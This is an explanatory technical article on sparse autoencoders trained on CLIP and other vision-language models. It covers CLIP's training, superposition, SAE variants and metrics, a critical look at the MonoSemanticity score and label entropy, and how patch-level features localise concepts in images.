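# Sparse autoencoders on CLIP and other vision-language models: what the features are and how adaptation changes them

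## CLIP and the sparse autoencoder

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an OpenAI model that turns images and text into vectors, so that an image and a caption that fits it get similar vectors. It recognises a wide range of things without task-specific training, and it supplies the image-reading part of many larger systems, including chatbots that accept photographs. The meaning of the individual numbers in its vectors is much less clear. Researchers try to find out by training a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on those vectors. The SAE rewrites each vector as a short list of active *features* from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these features match a *concept*, something a person can recognise and name, such as "striped" or "hen". Researchers can also use the dictionary to study whether a CLIP model adapted to a new task contains new concepts or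 uses the old ones differently.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each end in a linear projection into a shared space, where every vector is scaled to length 1. The inner product of two vectors is then their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

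The team first tried to make the network predict the words of each caption, which proved slow. The task they settled on is easier: given a batch of images and captions, work out which caption goes with which image. A batch holds $N$ = 32,768 pairs, so there are $N^2$ possible pairings, about a billion, of which $N$ are right. Training raises the cosine similarity of the right pairings and lowers it for the wrong ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, divided by a learned temperature $\tau$, the loss is

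$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term trains the model to pick the right caption for each image, and the second trains it to pick the right image for each caption. Both terms compare scores within a batch, so a matching caption only has to score higher than the other captions. In practice, image vectors and text vectors stay in separate regions of the space (the "modality gap").

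The same comparison can be used to classify images. To sort photographs into classes, one writes a short text for each class, by default "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the texts, and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it uses no labelled examples of the task. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. Accuracy depends on the wording of the text. A bare class name such as "crane" could mean the bird or the machine, and averaging the vectors of 80 different templates added 3.5 percentage points over the default template alone.

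Zero-shot CLIP is weak on satellite images, on counting objects and on spotting tumours in tissue samples. On most datasets, Radford and colleagues found that it scored 10 to 25% lower than linear classifiers trained with full labels on CLIP's own image vectors. Zero-shot CLIP is also a linear classifier on those vectors, so they must already hold information that is missed when classifying with the class texts. An adaptation method could therefore improve accuracy without adding new information to the image vectors.

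### Tokens, layers and the final embedding

Most SAE work on CLIP uses versions whose image encoder is a vision transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses ViT-B/16, which divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid of squares and represents each square by a vector of 768 numbers, called a *patch token*. Another vector, the *CLS token*, represents the whole image.

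These 197 vectors pass through 12 layers. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites a token's vector. Each adds its output to it, so the vector after layer $\ell$ is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right).$$

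This running sum is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, CLIP projects only the CLS token into the shared space, which has 512 dimensions in ViT-B/16 and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14. The result is the *final embedding*, which CLIP compares with the text vectors. A patch can therefore affect the classification only through the information attention has moved from it into the CLS token.

An SAE can take any of these vectors as input, and the choice limits which features it can find. Lim and colleagues used every token from the residual stream after layer 11, which let them locate where in an image a feature fires. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) mostly used the CLS token, at several depths. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) used the final embedding, which allowed the same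 SAE to run on images and text.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A network's *activation* at a given layer is the vector it computes there for a given input, and each coordinate of that vector is a *neuron*. Individual CLIP neurons are often hard to interpret from the images that activate them most, because one neuron can respond to unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* describes a CLIP neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*, and they call a unit that responds to only one concept *monosemantic*.

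We shouldn't expect individual coordinates of CLIP's final embedding to match concepts. Applying the same rotation to every image and text vector leaves all the cosine similarities unchanged, so the training loss is the same whichever axes are used. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe such a space as having no privileged basis, and they say the same of a transformer's residual stream. If concepts are represented in these spaces at all, each is more likely to correspond to some direction than to a coordinate axis. According to this *linear representation hypothesis*, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, where each weight measures how strongly its concept is present.

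Elhage and colleagues add a second hypothesis, *superposition*, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Only $d$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular, but the number that can be *almost* perpendicular grows exponentially with $d$. Directions that overlap cause *interference*, meaning that a reading along one picks up some of the other. Interference stays low as long as few concepts are present at once. Photographs generally meet this condition, since most contain no hen, no ruler and no cellphone. In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to compress five artificial inputs into two dimensions. When the inputs were usually active together, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each input was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

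Elhage and colleagues note that it is less certain how far this carries over to large models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which two concepts lie on perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both concepts, although the directions do not overlap. Not all representations are linear, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many counterexamples and treats the linear hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. SAEs do not need the full theory to hold, though, because a sparse, readable decomposition would be useful even if it missed some of what the model computes.

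### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder, usually of one linear layer each. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and an SAE with $n$ features,

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder subtracts an offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation, takes the inner product of the result with one learned vector per feature, adds a bias, and applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The result $z$ is a list of $n$ activation strengths, or codes, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's *decoder direction*, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to rebuild the activation as $\hat{x}$. A *feature* is one of these $n$ units, with its strength and its direction; many authors call it a latent or, confusingly, a neuron.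 The *dictionary* is the full set of decoder directions.

Training needs no labels. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty is what makes the codes sparse. It would be more natural to penalise the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The decoder directions must have length 1, or the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

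This loss has no term for whether a feature matches a concept or makes sense to people. Features often turn out to be readable, but that is an empirical finding and has to be checked for each SAE.

### Three directions in a plane

A case small enough to do by hand shows what the encoder can and cannot recover. Take two dimensions and three unit directions at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

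*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for red, green and blue. The inner product of any two is −½. If the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, with no biases and no penalty, each feature's strength is the inner product of the input with that feature's direction, or zero if the product is negative.

The input (2, 0) is twice the first direction. Its inner products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference, and the ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative. The codes are therefore 2, 0, 0, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which is exactly the input.

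Suppose the input is $d_1 + d_2$, which is (½, √3/2). The correct codes would be 1, 1, 0. The inner product of the input with $d_1$ is ½, because $d_1$ contributes 1 and $d_2$ contributes −½. By symmetry, the second feature also gets ½. The third gets −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. The codes are therefore 0.5, 0.5, 0, and the decoder returns a vector with the right direction but half the length. The codes identify the right two concepts but underestimate both, because $d_1$ and $d_2$ have a negative inner product.

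Better encoder weights do not fix this. For the first feature to read 1 whether or not one of the others is present, its encoder vector would have to be perpendicular to both $d_2$ and $d_3$, and in a plane only the zero vector is. When at most two of the three colours are present, the information is still there, but the one-step encoder fails to recover it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the point in the plane then determines the amounts uniquely, so a slower method that searches for the best sparse combination could find them. When all three directions are present in equal strength, they sum to (0, 0), the same as no input, and as Shi and colleagues observe, no decoder can tell the two apart.

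CLIP's spaces have more dimensions than a plane, so features can overlap less. Among $n$ unit directions in $d$ dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$, which is known as the Welch bound. This minimum is the ½ above for three directions in a plane, and about 0.036 for the 49,152 features that Lim and colleagues fit into 768 dimensions. Real dictionaries are unlikely to reach it, since related concepts probably lie closer together than a perfectly even arrangement would put them. Interference should therefore be worst between concepts that resemble each other and appear together.

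### Three ways to enforce sparsity

The penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ also weakens the codes through *shrinkage*, which is unrelated to overlap. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a single feature. Suppose the correct strength is 1. The SAE minimises $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the minimum lies at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the feature's code is ½. By the same calculation, a concept whose true strength is below $\lambda/2$ gets a code of zero, so faint concepts lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones.

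The TopK SAE drops the penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. It keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each input and sets the others to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested whether this removes shrinkage, using SAEs on language models. They kept the same active features and looked for strengths that reconstructed the input better. These were on average higher than the encoder's own strengths in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. However, TopK gives every input $k$ features, so a patch of blank sky gets as many as a crowded market. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is "likely suboptimal".

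*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes TopK's fixed count by keeping the $n \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $n$ inputs, so each input has $k$ active features only on average. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the BatchTopK SAE used a single feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others, and rebuilt activations better than TopK at the same average. Because this rule makes an input's codes depend on what else is in the batch, after training the SAE instead uses a fixed threshold, estimated from many batches, and zeroes every strength below it. The threshold isn't guaranteed to keep the average at $k$ on activations from elsewhere, such as a fine-tuned copy of the model, so a change in the number of active features may reflect the threshold as much as the model.

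All three have been used on CLIP. Lim and colleagues train with ReLU and the $L_1$ penalty, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* uses BatchTopK with $k$ = 20, and Zaigrajew and colleagues compare ReLU and TopK with their own Matryoshka SAE, which trains at several values of $k$ at once. Because the methods differ, strengths and counts from different papers are hard to compare directly.

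### Width, sparsity, error and dead features

The *width* of an SAE is its number of features. Researchers often report it as a multiple of the activation's size, called the expansion factor. Lim and colleagues use a factor of 64. Zaigrajew and colleagues use 8, 16 and 32, which gives 6,144 to 24,576 features for ViT-L/14.

*Sparsity* usually means the average number of features active on an input, written $L_0$. Zaigrajew and colleagues use the same symbol for the share of features that are *zero*, so a higher value means sparser. They report a sparsity of about 80% for their method, which in a dictionary of 6,144 features means about 1,200 are active at once, more than the 768 numbers in the vector the SAE reconstructs.

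For reconstruction the common measure is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), the squared error divided by the variance of the activations:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}.$$

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$. Low FVU trades off against sparsity. On CLIP embeddings of ImageNet images, Zaigrajew and colleagues measured an FVU of 0.172 for a TopK SAE with $k$ = 64 and 0.011 with $k$ = 256. A ReLU SAE reached 0.004, but only about 65% of its features were at zero.

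A low FVU doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful structure or preserved what the model uses. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could give every activation its own feature, and so reconstruct each one with a single active feature while revealing no structure. Small errors can also affect information the model uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their largest SAE, which had 16 million features, its performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

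Some features, called *dead features*, never fire, so they take up room in the dictionary and contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues, who count a feature as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, found that up to 90% were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct some of the remaining error. In the TopK SAEs that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained on CLIP, about 5% were dead.

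### From language models to CLIP

The idea of describing a signal with a few elements from an oversized dictionary goes back to signal processing in the 1990s, and Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 how to learn such a dictionary from natural images. The current use of SAEs began with language models in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and, separately, Cunningham and colleagues trained them on the activations of small models and found features far easier to interpret than neurons. According to Lim and colleagues, Fry and Daujotas each extracted interpretable features from CLIP's image encoder in 2024, and Daujotas then used them to edit the output of an image generator. In the same year, Rao and colleagues named features by matching them to words through CLIP's text encoder, and built a classifier that bases its decisions on the named concepts. Lim and colleagues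 then extended the SAE to every patch token and were the first to use one to compare CLIP before and after adaptation.

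## What makes a feature monosemantic, and how it is measured

The obvious way to check whether an SAE's features match concepts is to look at the images that activate each one most. This works for a handful of features, but it is impractical for the 49,152 in Lim and colleagues' dictionary, and two people may disagree about what the images show. A score would help, but it is unclear what it should measure.

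### Monosemantic, interpretable, nameable, class-specific

Three other properties often accompany monosemanticity (responding to only one concept) and are easy to confuse with it. A feature is *interpretable* if a person can look at some of the images it fires on and predict which others it will fire on. It is *nameable* if a word or short phrase describes what it responds to. It is *class-specific* if it fires almost only on images with one label in some dataset, such as "hen" in ImageNet.

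A feature can be monosemantic, interpretable, nameable or class-specific without being all four. A neuron that fires only for cellphones and rulers is polysemantic, but it is interpretable because its firing is easy to predict. A feature for stripes is monosemantic and nameable but not class-specific, since it fires on zebras, tigers and shirts. Another feature might not be nameable because it responds to a certain kind of cluttered, dimly lit room that people recognise at once but have no word for. A feature that fires on both koalas and eucalyptus leaves could be class-specific without being monosemantic, if eucalyptus appears in the dataset only next to koalas.

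"One concept" is vague. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) use a definition from psychology in which a concept is "the label of a set of things that have something in common". Almost any set of pictures fits that definition at some level of abstraction. In one of their SAEs on CLIP, a group of features for birds also includes angels, probably because of the wings and feathers. The group covers one concept if "winged creature" counts as a concept, but two if birds and angels are counted separately. Any measure of monosemanticity therefore has to set a level of detail.

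### The MonoSemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* defines monosemanticity as the similarity between the inputs that strongly activate a unit. Its MonoSemanticity score can be computed for both SAE features and the original model's neurons. The calculation needs a large, varied set of images from outside the SAE's training data and a second image encoder to measure how similar the images are. The main results use DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions.

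For each pair of images, one first computes the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of their vectors in the reference encoder. Next, one rescales the unit's activations $a_n$ to run from 0 to 1 across the whole image set:

$$\tilde{a}_n = \frac{a_n - \min a}{\max a - \min a}.$$

The score is the average similarity over all pairs, with each pair weighted by the product of its two rescaled activations:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}.$$

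A pair of images counts for a lot only if both activate the unit strongly. Weighting pairs this way also removes the need to choose how many top images to compare. That number would be hard to set, because a koala feature may have fifty relevant images and a grass feature thousands. Scores can range from −1 to 1. Of two features that scored 0.9, one fired on close-up koalas and the other on hockey scenes. Features with lower scores fired on increasingly mixed pictures.

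### Which denominator

An earlier preprint of the same paper printed a different formula, which divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight. This can change the score a lot. For example, if two of four images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and activate the feature fully, while the other two do not activate it, only one of the six pairs has any weight. Dividing by the number of pairs gives 0.9/6 = 0.15, and dividing by the total weight gives 0.9/1 = 0.9.

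With more images, the preprint's formula gives sparse features scores close to zero. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class. A feature that fired fully on all 50 koala images and on no others would score less than 0.000001, even if each pair of koala images had a similarity of 0.9. The preprint reports scores of up to 1.00, so they cannot have come from its printed formula. The team's code divides by the total weight, as the published version does.

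Grandien and colleagues also divide by the total weight, but their sum, as printed, includes each image's pairing with itself, which always has a similarity of 1. For the four images this gives (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.95. The difference shrinks as a feature fires on more images, to only 0.001 with 100 equally active ones. It matters most for a feature that fires on a single image. Such a feature scores a perfect 1 if self-pairs count, but the original team's code gives it no score and lists it as dead.

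The version with self-pairs has a simpler form. Let $e_n$ be the reference encoder's vector for image $n$, scaled to length 1, and let $w_n$ be that image's share of the unit's total rescaled activation. Then the score equals

$$\Big\lVert \sum_n w_n e_n \Big\rVert^2,$$

the squared length of the weighted average vector. If the images that activate a feature all point the same way in the reference space, their average keeps a length near 1. If they point in many directions, they mostly cancel. This form needs only one pass over the images. Grandien and colleagues spent about 225 GPU-hours evaluating their SAEs, more of it on this score's pairwise similarities than on anything else.

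### Agreement with people

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tested the score against the judgement of 71 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each of 1,000 questions, participants saw two grids, one for each of two units, showing the 16 images that activated that unit most strongly. They were asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people answered each question, for two cents an answer, and the majority answer was used. The units came from CLIP's last layer, from two SAEs on that layer, and from an SAE on SigLIP, a similar image-text model.

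The majority's choice matched the score in 82.8% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the units' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The preprint's text gives lower figures (79.0% overall, rising from 55.7% to 93.5%), although a table in its appendix already shows a rise from 56% to 100%.

The overall figure weights all score gaps from 0 to 0.9 equally. The team chose pairs so that these gaps were roughly equally common in the study, but they aren't in a typical dictionary. In the BatchTopK SAE that supplied some of the units, scores average 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so two features picked at random usually differ by less than 0.3. If the scores were normally distributed, the study's agreement rates would imply that people agree with the score on about two-thirds of random pairs.

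The study also asked participants mainly about similarity, which is what the score computes. It did not ask them to name the shared concept or predict whether a seventeenth image belonged. The study is therefore good evidence that the score tracks how alike a unit's top images look to people, but weaker evidence that a high-scoring unit responds to one concept.

### Why every raw neuron scores 0.01

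In each CLIP layer tested, the best neuron has a monosemanticity score of 0.01, while the best feature of an SAE with the same number of units scores between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. The average across all neurons is 0.0135, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. It would be strange for CLIP's neurons to all be polysemantic to nearly the same degree.

A unit that responds equally to every image has a score equal to the average similarity of random image pairs. For DINOv2, Grandien and colleagues put that baseline at about 0.01, on a different set of images. The neurons' scores are therefore hardly distinguishable from chance, largely because of the rescaling. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so those images drop out of the calculation. A neuron takes both positive and negative values, and rescaling sets only the lowest to 0. Ordinary images end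 up somewhere in the middle of the range and all keep substantial weight.

Suppose a neuron's rescaled activation is 1 on the 50 koala images and 0.5 on the other 49,950. Its top 50 images are all koalas, so a person shown them would call it a koala neuron. But koalas make up only 0.2% of its total activation, and pairs of koalas get about four millionths of the weight, so the neuron would score about 0.01, like all the others.

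So the score of 0.01 does not show that a neuron's top images are unrelated. Researchers have found some neurons by inspection whose top images are a mixture, but the score would be low even if a neuron's top images were related. A fairer comparison would compute the score after zeroing all but each neuron's strongest activations, keeping about as many as a typical feature has. The published comparison does not do this.

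One of the paper's main results is that about 90% of the features in an SAE as wide as the original layer score higher than the neurons. The neurons score at chance, so this means that about 90% of the features activate more strongly on images that are more alike than random ones. That is an achievement for a method that uses no labels, but it is much weaker than monosemanticity.

### Layer, width and sparsity

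The paper's main table gives only the highest score in each SAE. Averages from the preprint's appendix lead to a different picture. Here are both for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 20 active features, with the best score in brackets:

| CLIP layer | Same width as layer | 4 times as wide | 64 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.03 (0.61) | 0.04 (0.71) | 0.03 (1.00) |
| 17 | 0.05 (0.65) | 0.08 (0.86) | 0.06 (1.00) |
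| 22 | 0.14 (0.66) | 0.20 (0.80) | 0.17 (1.00) |
| 23 | 0.15 (0.73) | 0.20 (0.83) | 0.17 (1.00) |
| Final embedding | 0.12 (0.57) | 0.19 (0.78) | 0.13 (1.00) |

The best score comes from a single feature, so it tends to rise with the number of features, which on the final embedding ranges from 768 in the narrowest SAE to 49,152 in the widest. A feature that hardly ever fires can also get a top score. In the team's code, the score of a feature that fires on exactly two images is the similarity of those two, so a pair of near-duplicate photographs is enough for 1.00. Near-duplicates are a likely explanation for the perfect scores in the right-hand column, since different close-ups of koalas reached only 0.9. The lowest scores in the widest SAEs, between −0.10 and −0.14, would be expected if other features fire on a few unrelated images.

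On average, features from layers 22 and 23 score several times higher than features from layer 11, a difference that the best scores do not show. The layer 11 features score low either because they are more polysemantic or because they respond to textures and colours that occur on very different objects.

Average scores rise with dictionary width until the dictionary is four to eight times as wide as the layer, or a little wider, and then fall. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports the same pattern for Matryoshka SAEs on the final embedding, where scores are lower overall in the widest dictionary than in the narrowest. The number of features above any given score still grows with width, so a wide dictionary contains more high-scoring features but also a larger share of low-scoring ones.

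Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries, usually have slightly higher average scores than BatchTopK SAEs but explain two or three percentage points less variance. This advantage may depend on the setting. Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs with the same kind of nesting on captioned web images, with 64 active features instead of 20, and found scores close to the random baseline. Their average covers only the features that fitted into a hierarchy, about 1,000 of 6,144, so the two results are not directly comparable.

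Sparsity has a stronger effect than width. The next table is for Matryoshka SAEs on the final embedding, where $K$ is the average number of active features in training and the variance explained, $R^2$, is 1 minus the FVU:

| $K$ | Variance explained | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

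The preprint's caption lists these SAEs as 16 times as wide as the layer, but the row for $K$ = 20 matches the preprint's results for SAEs of the same width as the layer, so the caption is probably wrong.

An SAE with about one active feature per image mostly sorts images into groups. These groups can be quite uniform, which explains the high scores, but the SAE leaves more than two-thirds of the variance unexplained. At $K$ = 50 it reconstructs much more, and the average score drops to 0.07. An SAE can therefore easily score higher by describing less of each image, so comparing the scores of two SAEs is not very informative unless they reconstruct about equally well. The researchers chose $K$ = 20 as a compromise.

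SAE features also improve on neurons in encoders other than CLIP. With CLIP as the reference encoder, SigLIP's last-layer neurons score 0.48 on average, while the features of an equally wide SAE average 0.61. The paper also tests AIMv2 and WebSSL, which is trained without text. It reports only the best scores for these two, 0.79 for WebSSL and 0.59 for AIMv2 at equal width.

### Cases where the score misleads

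A polysemantic feature and a monosemantic one can get the same score. Suppose a polysemantic feature fires equally on many koala photographs and many hockey photographs. Two images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, and a koala and a hockey scene have a similarity of 0. Half the pairs are of the same kind, so the score, which is the average similarity, is 0.45. A monosemantic feature for a broader concept, whose images all have a similarity of 0.45 to one another, also scores 0.45.

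Grandien and colleagues use the score as a proxy for how specific a feature is, and count a link between a general and a specific feature as correct if the general one scores lower. This is reasonable when the features are already known to be coherent. But a low score is then taken as a sign of abstraction in their work, and as a sign of polysemanticity in the paper that introduced the score.

Features for colour, pattern or style probably have the same ambiguity. The preprint shows a feature that the researchers labelled "polka dots". Dresses, mugs and wallpaper can all have dots and little else in common. A person looking for the common element might name it immediately, but the score depends on how much weight the reference encoder gives to pattern relative to object.

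Written words cause a different problem. A feature might fire both on photographs of hens and on signs that read "hen". Such a feature is plausible because CLIP learns from captions, and by meaning it represents one concept. DINOv2 learns without captions, so it probably places the signs near other signs and far from the hens, which lowers the feature's score. Using CLIP as the reference encoder might place them closer together, but it might also inflate the scores of features that mix different meanings of a word. In one of Grandien and colleagues' SAEs, for example, a general feature for "pool" covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, apparently because of the shared word.

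The scale of the scores also depends on the reference encoder. CLIP ViT-L's neurons average 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with CLIP ViT-B/32, because CLIP's image vectors are all fairly similar to one another. A score of 0.5 is therefore well above average with DINOv2 but close to chance with CLIP. Subtracting the neurons' average from a score and dividing by 1 minus that average makes the two scales easier to compare. An equally wide Matryoshka SAE on the final embedding averages 0.16 with DINOv2 and 0.59 with CLIP, or 0.15 and 0.21 after this adjustment. The choice of encoder matters less for ranking, since scores from the two encoders agreed with people about equally often in the user study.

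The score does not penalize a feature for failing to fire on images of its concept. A feature that fires on a tenth of all koala photographs can score as well as one that fires on all of them. The score can also fail to detect *absorption*, where a general feature does not fire when a more specific one does. For example, a tennis feature that stays off whenever a tennis-racket feature is on may still have very uniform top images. Grandien and colleagues therefore add a separate measure, the share of images activating the specific feature that also activate the general one.

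### Label entropy and other measures

If the images have class labels, there is a simpler measure that needs no reference encoder. *Label entropy*, which Lim and colleagues use to describe their features, measures how widely a feature's activation is spread across classes. If $p_c$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on images of class $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

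A feature that fires only on hens has an entropy of 0 bits. One that divides its activation equally between two classes has 1 bit, and one that spreads it evenly over all 1,000 ImageNet classes has about 10.

This entropy measures how class-specific a feature is, so it can mislead as a measure of monosemanticity. A stripes feature that fires equally on zebras and tigers has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a feature that fires equally on cellphones and rulers. The result also depends on how finely the classes are divided. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, so a feature for dogs in general can exceed 6.6 bits, while a feature for hens stays at 0. Rarely active features also score low regardless of what they respond to. A feature that fires on only two images cannot exceed 1 bit, even if the images are unrelated.

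Entropy and the MonoSemanticity score are more useful together. High entropy with a high score suggests a visual property that several classes share. Low entropy with a low score suggests either one class photographed in many ways or several different things under one label, and telling these apart still requires looking at the images.

Researchers also check the dictionary as a whole, for example to see whether its features duplicate one another. In the preprint, only about 0.02% of pairs among 12,278 features share even one of their top 16 training images. This means almost no pairs are exact copies, but two features could still represent the same concept. ImageNet has over a thousand training photographs for most classes, so two koala features could easily have different top 16 images.

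Another test is whether the same features appear when training starts from a different random seed. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* compares the dictionaries of SAEs trained with five seeds. Stability was only 0.16 across all 4,096 features, but 0.92 for the 512 that contributed most to reconstruction. A rarely used feature can therefore score well in one SAE and have no close counterpart in another trained on the same model.

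## Where a feature fires in an image and whether the model uses it

The images that activate a feature most strongly can look very similar even if the feature has no effect on CLIP's answers. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about vision models in general, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls for explanations that people can test in controlled experiments and use to change what a model does. In such experiments, researchers switch a feature off or force it on, then compare the model's output before and after. An SAE trained on patch tokens can show where in an image a feature fires, but the location is a less reliable guide to what made the feature fire than it seems.

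### From patches to classes

Lim and colleagues call their SAE PatchSAE. It takes an image's 197 tokens after layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16 and encodes each one separately into 49,152 strengths. Write $h_{ij}[s]$ for the strength of feature $s$ on token $j$ of image $i$. The feature counts as active on that token if its strength is above 0.2. Its image-level activation is the number of tokens it is active on, and its class-level activation adds up these numbers over all images of a class $c$:

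$$a_i[s] = \sum_{j=1}^{197} \mathbb{1}\left(h_{ij}[s] > 0.2\right), \qquad a_c[s] = \sum_{i \in c} a_i[s].$$

The same sum over a whole dataset gives a dataset-level activation.

If a hen feature is active on 30 tokens of one hen photograph and 12 of another, the two photographs add 42 to its class-level activation. The count doesn't depend on how far an activation exceeds the 0.2 threshold, so a feature that barely passes it on 100 grass tokens ranks above one that fires strongly on 20 hen tokens. A class's top features may therefore represent common backgrounds as well as the object.

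Lim and colleagues map a feature by multiplying each image patch by the feature's strength there. This soft mask darkens patches where the feature is inactive and shows the others in proportion to its strength. In one example, a hen feature fires on the bird in two photographs that differ in style and background, while features for "yellow" and "net" each fire in only one.

The SAE was trained only on ImageNet, but its features often keep their meaning on other datasets. In a collection of food photographs, a feature for hockey and skating picks out one with a hockey game in the background. On flowers and pets, the feature activates weakly, and its top images have no clear connection to hockey.

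### Depth and choice of tokens

Lim and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE at four depths, and at layer 11 also trained one on the CLS token alone:

| Layer | Training tokens | Active features per token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 243 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | All | 299 | 0.0007 |
| 8 | All | 182 | 0.0010 |
| 11 | All | 149 | 0.0025 |
| 11 | CLS only | 25 | 0.0009 |

The errors are not divided by the variance of the activations, so they don't show which layer the SAE reconstructs best. The features differ more clearly between layers. For a patch of a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the three strongest features at layer 11 represent the bridge. Those at layers 5 and 8 respond to its triangular shape, and those at layer 2 respond to the patch itself, with no recognisable pattern.

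An SAE trained only on the CLS token needs far fewer features per vector, but it can't locate anything in the image. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in feature counts in CLIP ViT-B/32, which has larger patches. Patch tokens typically activated 300 to 700 features each, with more near the centre of the image, while the CLS token activated few until about layer 6 or 7.

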